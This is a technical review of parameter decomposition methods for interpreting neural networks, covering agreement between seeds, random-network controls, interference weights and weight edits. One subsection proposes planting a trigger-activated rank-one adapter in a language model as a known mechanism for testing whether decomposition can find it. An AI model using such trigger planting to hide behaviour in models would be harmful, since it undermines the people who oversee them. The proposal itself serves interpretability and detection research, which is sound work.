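cosine of the matrices = (cosine of U₁ and U₂) × (cosine of V₁ and V₂)

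Two subcomponents whose write vectors and read vectors both have a cosine of 0.7 therefore have a cosine of only 0.49 as matrices. The two averages in the table multiply to 0.25. The measured 0.28 is slightly higher, probably because subcomponents with well-matched write vectors tend to have well-matched read vectors too.

The whole-subcomponent score is the right one for judging whether two runs found the same parts, because a mechanism is defined by both what it reads and what it writes. It is also unaffected by reversing the signs of both U and V, which leaves the matrix unchanged. Comparing write vectors alone can miss perfect matches unless their sign is ignored.

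An agreement of 0.28 is far above chance but far below what the toy results imply. SPD matched the known parts of the 40-feature model with an MMCS of 1.000, and two runs that both match the true parts must also match each other. For example, if a component from each run has a cosine of 0.99 with the same true part, each is about 8 degrees from that part, so the two components are at most about 16 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.96.

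The same reasoning works backwards from the cosine between two runs. A cosine of 0.28 is an angle of 74 degrees, so if there is one true part, at least one run must be 37 degrees or more away from it, a cosine of at most 0.80. If the runs err in unrelated directions, each would have a cosine of about √0.28 = 0.53 with the true part.

Bushnaq and colleagues give only averages across subcomponents, which could hide a lot of variation. The average would be 0.28 if 27 per cent of subcomponents recurred exactly and the rest matched no better than chance, but also if every subcomponent scored about 0.28. Only in the first case would there be a reliable core that users could identify by rerunning the method.

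Dead subcomponents are unlikely to be the explanation. About three quarters of the subcomponents in the published run were dead. If the average had included that many at chance level, the remaining quarter would have had to average above 1, which is impossible.

Two runs can disagree harmlessly, for example by choosing different perpendicular axes for the two-by-two identity matrix. If the axes differ by 45 degrees, each vector's best match has a cosine of 0.71 and each piece's best match has a cosine of 0.50, although both runs have found the same rank-two component. Grouping the subcomponents should remove such disagreement, but it raised VPD's score only from 0.28 to 0.32, so either most of the disagreement has another source or the grouping was poor. The grouping may have been poor because Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully, and their procedure cannot group subcomponents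 that work together at different positions in the text.

The transcoder results suggest that agreement between seeds depends heavily on the training objective. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output agreed much better than VPD's read or write vectors did. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on the model's final output instead, as VPD is, their agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.44, slightly below VPD's. Many internal arrangements can produce the same final output, so training on it probably makes the result depend more on the seed.

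Training VPD to reproduce the model's internal activations might make its decompositions more consistent across seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues don't usually do this because those activations include harmless interference. Even without this training, VPD reproduces them fairly well, with an error of 0.41, compared with 0.33 when it is trained to minimize that error directly. Bushnaq and colleagues don't say whether the direct training also improved agreement between seeds.

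### Adding capacity

Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the published number of subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648). Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting a subcomponent as used if it was active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. But transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units used nearly all their units.

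This is good evidence that VPD leaves extra subcomponents unused instead of splitting parts among them. But even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the sweep does not show what happens when there are too few. A stable count also does not show that the runs found the same parts, since two runs could each use 7,000 subcomponents and have none in common.

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for splitting directly by matching parts between runs of different sizes. They counted two parts as a match if their write vectors in the second matrix of an MLP layer had a cosine above 0.5. Of the subcomponents in the half-size run, 2.7 per cent had more than one match in the run eight times larger. For transcoders, also with an eightfold increase, the figure was 57 per cent.

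Low similarity between runs could by itself lower the 2.7 per cent figure, because a subcomponent with no match cannot have two. The average best-match similarity for write vectors between seeds was 0.48, just below the cut-off. If a method split every part in two but also pointed all its vectors in new directions on each run, this test would detect no splitting.

The size of this effect depends on how many subcomponents had at least one match. If half did, about 5 per cent of those had several. The rate among matched subcomponents could reach 57 per cent only if fewer than 5 per cent of all subcomponents had any match. That is unlikely, because Bushnaq and colleagues say that the results are qualitatively stable for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, and at 0.3 many more should match. If runs of different sizes agree about as well as runs with different seeds, at least a quarter of the write vectors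 must have a match above 0.3 for the average to reach 0.48.

Low similarity therefore makes VPD look better in this comparison, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. The stable count is stronger evidence against splitting because it requires no matching. A better matching test would report splits as a share of the subcomponents that have at least one match. It would also compare read vectors, since two subcomponents can write in the same direction while responding to unrelated inputs.

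### Why runs disagree

Researchers have studied the effect of seeds more thoroughly in sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They matched the features one to one, first by their read vectors and then by their write vectors, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The share was 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

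The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of features with no real counterpart. Some of the unmatched features had clear, accurate explanations, so the readability of VPD's subcomponents doesn't show that they would recur in another run. One-to-one matching could lower VPD's scores but not raise them, because MMCS already compares every subcomponent with its closest match.

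Decompositions may disagree because they were trained too little. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one set-up on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's much earlier. A decomposition can therefore reproduce a model accurately before its parts have settled. VPD decompositions might also agree more with longer training.

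More training does not make every feature reproducible, though. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8 per cent of features still reappeared in almost no other run. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of it converges on the same features as one trained on all of it. But they have to assume that only one set of features minimizes the loss, which is the point in dispute.

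Spare capacity can also cause disagreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an argument for making consistency a standard test, built artificial data from known features and measured both recovery of those features and agreement between seeds:

| True features | Learned features | Recovery | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

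With twice as many learned features as true ones, several learned features could match the same true one almost equally well, and the outcome differed between runs. The runs recovered the true features nearly perfectly despite agreeing less well with each other, so agreement can understate how much a method has found. This is a weaker explanation for imperfect agreement in VPD, because its spare subcomponents seem to become inactive instead of duplicating the others.

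How often a feature is active may matter more. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Many VPD subcomponents are rarely active, so breaking VPD's scores down by frequency would show whether the more frequently active ones agree better between runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues investigated whether unstable features are noise. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space.

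An artificial example shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs found the same plane but divided it differently, as with the axes of the identity matrix.

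To test whether the disagreement between VPD runs is of this kind, one could add up the active subcomponents of each matrix for each input in two runs and compare the sums. If the sums agree, both runs found the same weights to be necessary and only divided them differently. If the sums differ as much as the subcomponents do, the runs differ in which weights they identify as used by the model.

### Whether there is one right decomposition

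VPD's low agreement could mean that the parts it finds are not the network's actual parts. It could also mean that the network has no single set of parts and many decompositions describe it equally faithfully.

Bushnaq and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They argue that neural networks learn well partly because many different solutions are good, which makes a good one easier to find. Similarly, there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that all meet VPD's requirements. They think agreement between seeds is desirable, all else being equal, but that mechanistic faithfulness is probably closer to what a decomposition method should achieve.

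Two trained networks might differ inside because many sets of weights can solve the same task. It does not follow that the weights of a single trained network, which is what VPD decomposes, can be divided up in many equally good ways. Better support for that view comes from specific cases, such as the identity matrix or several circuits that are active on every input, where VPD's losses do not determine the division. Nobody knows how much of a language model consists of such cases.

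Showing that many decompositions are equally faithful also requires showing that each one is faithful. The published decomposition breaks down under a long adversarial search, so it might disagree with other runs only because they are imperfect in different ways. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between autoencoders to the many local optima of the training loss, and local optima need not be equally good. If agreement rose as VPD became more robust, that would suggest the runs were approaching a single answer. If the runs all became robust and still disagreed, the case for many faithful decompositions would be much stronger.

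The amount of disagreement between seeds may depend on the type of decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports strong agreement between seeds for targeted decompositions of the same four-layer model. This may be because a targeted decomposition has to learn only a small number of mechanisms that are active constantly during training, while a full decomposition has to learn thousands, many of them rare.

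Work on circuits shows that loose requirements can allow many different explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly and, for each one, an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

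Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, under which intervening on the network must have the same effects as intervening on a proposed algorithm. Two different algorithms met it perfectly, so it did not single out one explanation. In further experiments, the number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it needs one more node.

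These results do not carry over directly to VPD. A circuit passed the first test if it worked with everything else removed, whereas VPD's parts must also work under other ablations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, and VPD's requirement is similar in spirit. It should rule out many of the alternatives, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one. Running VPD hundreds of times on a network this small would test this with little compute.

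Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough even if an incompatible explanation does the same. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know how the model works, because two incompatible accounts of its mechanisms cannot both be true.

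If many decompositions are equally faithful, the term "ground truth" is less apt, because it implies a single list of parts. A low score against one list might only mean that the method found another good one. SPD's near-perfect scores suggest that its losses favour a single decomposition in the toy models of superposition. Success on those toy models is weaker evidence about what SPD finds in a language model if the losses don't favour a single decomposition there.

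It also becomes harder to argue that anything with the required properties must be a mechanism. If two different sets of subcomponents have all four properties, those properties are not enough to show that either set is *the* mechanisms of the network. One could still call each set a faithful description, but some of its details would come from the seed.

Users can partly separate features of the model from features of a particular decomposition run by checking which findings recur across seeds. For example, a decomposition may contain a query and key pair that makes each position attend to the previous one. If other seeds also produce such a pair, even with somewhat different vectors, the finding is about the model. If some runs use one pair and others use ten subcomponents for the same behaviour, the behaviour is still a feature of the model, but the single pair is a product of the run.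 The same check would apply to the subcomponents that carry the femaleness of "princess", and Bushnaq and colleagues already have the runs needed for it.

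## Controls with planted mechanisms, random networks and edits

Decomposition runs with different seeds minimize the same losses, so they can agree on parts that the network does not use. Checking a decomposition's accuracy in a language model requires a mechanism known independently of the decomposition, as well as knowledge of what a decomposition looks like when there is no mechanism to find.

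### Planting a known mechanism

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the mechanisms of the resulting network are known in advance. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses it to build two networks that detect the letter a followed by the letter b. One network tests for the pair with a single joint rule. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is a and whether the current letter is b, then combines the answers. The two networks give identical outputs on all 30 strings of one to four letters, a total of 98 positions.

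The paper uses these networks to score interventions, but they would also make a good test for parameter decomposition. A method that finds mechanisms should return different parts for the two networks. If it returns the same parts for both, those parts reproduce the outputs but don't show how each network produces them. The tester still has to decide beforehand how many parts each program should have.

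Compiled weights are unlike trained ones. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition to resolve. The hand-coded network was also the hardest one for APD to decompose. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, has more natural weights. But its circuits specify only which attention heads and layers perform each step, so researchers could use them to check whether a component is in the right place, but not whether it contains the right weights.

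Nobody appears to have published a score for a parameter decomposition on Tracr or InterpBench networks. The toy induction transformer that Christensen and Smith decomposed comes closest, but its task does not determine the weights that carry out the two steps of induction.

A more informative test would plant a mechanism in a trained language model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small matrix that researchers train and add to a model's frozen weights. A rank-one adapter has the same form as a subcomponent, UVᵀ. A researcher could train one to make the model produce a certain word after a made-up trigger, add it permanently to the weights, and give the model to someone who does not know what was planted. The change in the weights would then be an exact ground truth for that one mechanism.

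The decomposition passes if one subcomponent closely matches the planted matrix in direction and length and is important mainly after the trigger, and if removing that subcomponent removes the new behaviour. The result should hold across seeds, and a decomposition of the unmodified model should contain no such match. The decomposition fails if, for example, the planted matrix is spread over several subcomponents, merged with an unrelated mechanism, left in the Delta remainder or marked unimportant when it is necessary for the model's output.

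The researcher has to choose the read vector V carefully, because the original matrix W also acts on inputs in that direction. If V has length 1, the new matrix maps it to WV + U. If WV is as long as U and at right angles to it, a subcomponent that captures everything the new matrix does with V has a cosine of only 0.71 with the planted matrix, even though it describes the new model correctly. Choosing a V for which WV is small avoids this problem.

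Planting several mechanisms with different frequencies would show which ones VPD misses. A VPD training batch has 32,768 positions, so a mechanism that the model uses once in a million tokens would appear about once every 30 batches. The test would also help interpret the average cosine of 0.28 between VPD runs with different seeds. If those runs recovered the planted mechanisms with a cosine of 0.95, their disagreement elsewhere would look more like harmless ambiguity. A cosine of 0.5 would mean that the method is inaccurate even where there is a definite answer.

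### Known groups of subcomponents

Mayner's comparison of ways to group subcomponents does score one step of parameter decomposition against known answers, in networks with up to three layers. Goodfire hosts the undated study, which has William Mayner's byline but does not state Mayner's role. (It also expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, which is not the method's name.)

SPD had produced 15 of the 20 decompositions, five each for networks with one, two and three layers, and VPD had produced the other five, for two-layer networks. Mayner compared ten measures of similarity between subcomponents, using each to sort the subcomponents into groups. The near-perfect score for joint activity depended on telling the procedure how many groups to form, which nobody would know for a language model. Mayner had predicted before the test that a gradient-based measure called Fisher cosine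 would win. It scored no better than a shuffled control, and this clear result is more credible because it contradicts Mayner's prediction.

The study provides less evidence about whether the subcomponents are right, because it starts from decompositions that had already split the input matrices as expected. It also leaves out every output matrix in the VPD decompositions, because they failed a quality check. The correct decomposition of the output matrices is disputed, so for VPD the benchmark covers only the easier half of the network.

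Mayner also grouped the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter language model. This model has no known groups to score against, so the test was how well a limited number of groups preserved its predictions. Joint activity again performed best. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups selected by joint activity cut the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for two gradient-based measures. Keeping only those groups restored 99.9 per cent of what was lost when all groups were off, while the groups selected by the other two measures restored almost nothing.

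The drop of 14.2 is suspiciously large, because it means "her" became about 1.5 million times less likely. Even if its probability had started at 1, it would have ended about 30 times lower than under a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Removing the joint-activity groups also disrupted unrelated text far more than removing the others did. These groups therefore probably include parts the model needs for almost everything, and the test cannot separate those parts from the mechanism for choosing a pronoun.

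### Interference between mechanisms

A decomposition can find the right parts and still misrepresent how they connect. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature affects another after both have passed through a shared layer. In the pentagon network, the unwanted readings of absent features come from interference weights, which exist only because five feature directions share a plane.

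Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using different seeds. The useful virtual weights were large and positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated between the copies. In a more realistic network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have removed the interference. They call the work very preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

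Turner, Wu and Batson have since measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). When the model reads the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other large weights are helpful, so size alone does not show whether a connection matters.

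Turner and colleagues expect connections between APD or VPD parts to show similar interference. A circuit drawn by comparing the write vector of one subcomponent with the read vector of a later one may therefore include connections that the model never uses. Cao and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the alignment of the two vectors by how strongly the components are active on the same text. This removes connections between components that are never active together, but harmful connections can remain between components that are.

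Olah and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that mechanisms may not add up in the weights. Suppose a network has to double two features but has only one dimension for both. It can point them in opposite directions and double both with a single weight of 2. If each feature had its own doubling mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would sum to 4 instead of 2. They suggest that weights may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum, and name APD among the methods that assume a sum.

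A parameter decomposition can handle this example by treating the single weight as one mechanism that serves both features, just as SPD treats the identity matrix. Olah and colleagues accept that this is tempting here but find it less natural when features share weights only partly. Suppose one circuit needs a weight of 2, another needs 3, and the network learns a weight of 3 because the first circuit still works with the larger value. A decomposition could split this weight into a shared part of 2 and an extra part of 1, which can be removed when only the first circuit is active. But the parts no longer correspond one to one with the circuits, and if reducing the weight from 3 to 2 disrupted the first circuit, the extra part would count as important for it too.

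A network's weights can always be split into parts that sum to them, but the objection makes it doubtful that those parts are the separate circuits someone would have drawn when designing the network. A planted test should include circuits that partly share weights, because a test whose circuits simply add together assumes the point in dispute.

Nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can remove a known interference component, as Shi and colleagues noted. In the pentagon network, a correct decomposition should keep only column 3 when feature 3 is present alone, which removes the unwanted readings for the other four features. When features 3 and 4 are both present, it should keep both columns, so the interference between them returns. Separation should therefore work best for features that rarely occur together.

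The harder toy network from Olah and colleagues would make a good test because its designers chose the matrix of connections it should compute. For each input, one could multiply the kept parts of its two weight matrices and compare the product with the intended connections and with the network's actual virtual weights. The decomposition would pass if the product were much closer to the intended connections, and fail if it reproduced the interference as strongly as the original network does. Failure could happen because the reconstruction losses reward matching the network's output, including any part that comes from interference.

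### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing. If a method breaks it into parts that are as few, as sparse and as easy to label as those from a trained network, these qualities cannot be evidence of learned mechanisms. They must come from the text, the architecture or the method.

For example, the input matrix of the compressed-computation model splits into one part per feature, but a random matrix of the same shape does too.

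Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the random-network control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest, and a third used the model's weights from before training. As a lower bound, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

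A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and each description was scored on how well it identified the text on which the feature was active. In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, while the lower bound stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which suggests that this control might be easier to pass with a model the size of VPD's.

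Heap and colleagues think the text may explain much of this. Words already occur sparsely, and a random network may preserve enough of that sparsity for an autoencoder to find features for individual words. One measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

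Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In different versions they fixed its read vectors at random values, fixed its write vectors, or forced the write vectors to stay close to their random starting points. They trained everything else as usual and compared the results with ordinary autoencoders:

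| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Autoencoders may still learn something despite these small gaps. Shi and colleagues point out that the partly random versions still learned a good deal, and that the editing test was informative at only one of the three sites tried. They also describe tests that random controls clearly fail. In one, features from a trained chess-playing transformer reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, while features from a random network scored 0.01. Random controls seem to do worse when a test better specifies the right answer.

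It is unclear whether anyone has decomposed an untrained language model with VPD. The published comparisons randomize the decomposition but use a trained target model. For example, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* compares the agreement between decompositions trained from two seeds with the agreement between a trained decomposition and an untrained one. This shows that training makes the decompositions more alike, but it doesn't test whether they would be less alike if the target model were untrained.

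The control would decompose a randomized copy of the four-layer model with the published recipe. In a network without learned modules, VPD should either need far more subcomponents per input than in the trained model, where L0 was 8.5 per matrix, or have a much higher reconstruction loss under a fresh adversarial search. Either result would count as a pass. If the two models gave similar numbers, sparsity and robustness would be weak evidence of learned mechanisms.

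A freshly initialized model used as a control may give every token nearly the same probability regardless of input. Removing all its subcomponents would then hardly change the output, so VPD could reach an L0 near zero without finding anything. Shuffling the trained weights, or resampling them at the same scale, should avoid much of this problem. Researchers should also report each reconstruction error as a share of the error caused by removing every subcomponent.

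The control from Korznikov and colleagues could also be adapted by fixing all the read vectors at random directions and training only the write vectors and causal importances. If a matrix has at least as many read vectors as input dimensions, some choice of write vectors will make the components sum to it exactly, so the sum constraint can still be met. If such a decomposition were nearly as sparse and robust as an ordinary one, there would be little reason to trust the read vectors that VPD learns.

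### Labels and intruder tests

To measure how interpretable VPD's subcomponents are, Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test, the same kind of odd-one-out task that Cao and colleagues later used on larger models. VPD's score improved drastically when they ignored causal importances below 0.1, making it competitive with transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained end to end. They justify the cut-off by noting that rounding these small importances to zero hardly affects the model's performance. The cut-off is reasonable, but the score partly depends on it.

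A high score means that the passages where a subcomponent is active have something in common. This favors narrow subcomponents, because one that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easier to recognize than one with a broad grammatical role. The narrow pieces of a partial lookup table could therefore score very well. Random networks are another reason for caution, because their features can score well by being tied to single tokens, without any learned computation.

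The test also examines only when a part is active, not what it does. Cao and colleagues checked what components do separately. They used an independently trained autoencoder to estimate which activation feature each component affects most, asked a language model whether the component and the feature had the same meaning, and subtracted the score for random pairs. This is a better basis for a label, but a component with a coherent input and a matching output could still come from one of many possible ways to divide the matrix.

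Automatic labels can also be wrong. In the four-layer model, the labels did not mention that two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text. A label is most useful as a prediction, which someone can test by checking on new text where the part is important and what happens when it is removed. If the prediction holds, the label describes the part well, but this does not show that the network itself has such a part.

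### Edits to a model's weights

Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to edit the model by hand. In layer 2, they found six subcomponents that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the write vector of one of these with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Because the colon has many other uses, the edit had to depend on context.

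Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with adapters trained to do the same thing, measuring side effects on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on text in general. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more on general text, while adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. They say that they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, and they call the investigation very preliminary.

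The comparison also relied on the decomposition to find the emoticons. Both the training examples and the measure of success used only tokens on which the chosen subcomponent was important. An emoticon that activated only the other five subcomponents would have been excluded from both, so the experiment does not show that the edit worked on all emoticons.

A later case study on the same decomposition tried to make the model unable to predict German while preserving its English. The only number trained was the strength of one layer 3 value-matrix subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Training on four German tokens was enough to raise the loss on German to the level of random guessing, while adding less than 0.1 to the loss on English. Adapters needed about 32 tokens to do as well. The best setting reversed the subcomponent's sign, which is outside the range of masks VPD trains for.

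The single-number edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training objective protected only English. Adapters often damaged both languages, even when restricted to the same matrix, so the edit's advantage did not come only from its location. An earlier attempt with 16 subcomponents had also damaged other languages. Most of those subcomponents had labels that referred to foreign text in general, which helped to diagnose and fix the problem.

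The edit had a hidden advantage, however, because VPD had already processed a large amount of German, French and Spanish text while learning the subcomponent, whereas the adapters saw only a little German and some English. The comparison would be fairer if the adapters also trained on other languages. The edit also damaged Italian, and closer inspection indicated that the subcomponent responds to Italian as well as German. The label was at fault, but not necessarily the subcomponent, since its activity would have predicted the damage.

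An edit can be useful even if the component it removes is not one of the network's own units. For example, removing the component of the two-by-two identity matrix along any axis, such as a diagonal, erases exactly that direction from the output, as predicted. Because this works for every axis, the success of these edits cannot show which axes, if any, are the network's own units.

The adapters also show that an edit can succeed without using one of the original model's mechanisms, since they were added afterwards and beat the emoticon edit on both measures. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders also supported edits about as well as fully trained ones. An edit needs a direction that separates the target text from other text and an output that has the desired effect, and many directions can meet both conditions.

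Edits are stronger evidence when the decomposition predicts something that a generic direction would not. The edit that swapped "np" and "pd" in the 12-layer model is better evidence than the emoticon edit because it reused the model's existing write vectors. Predictions barely changed on most other text, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons before the edit.

A suitable control would make the same edit with a read vector from a simple classifier trained on the same text to recognize the target. Before making either edit, the researcher would write down its expected effects and side effects. If the subcomponent's edit is more precise and its side effects are easier to predict, the decomposition has captured something about the model that the classifier did not. If the two edits do equally well, the subcomponent is convenient for editing, but calling it a mechanism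 requires other evidence.
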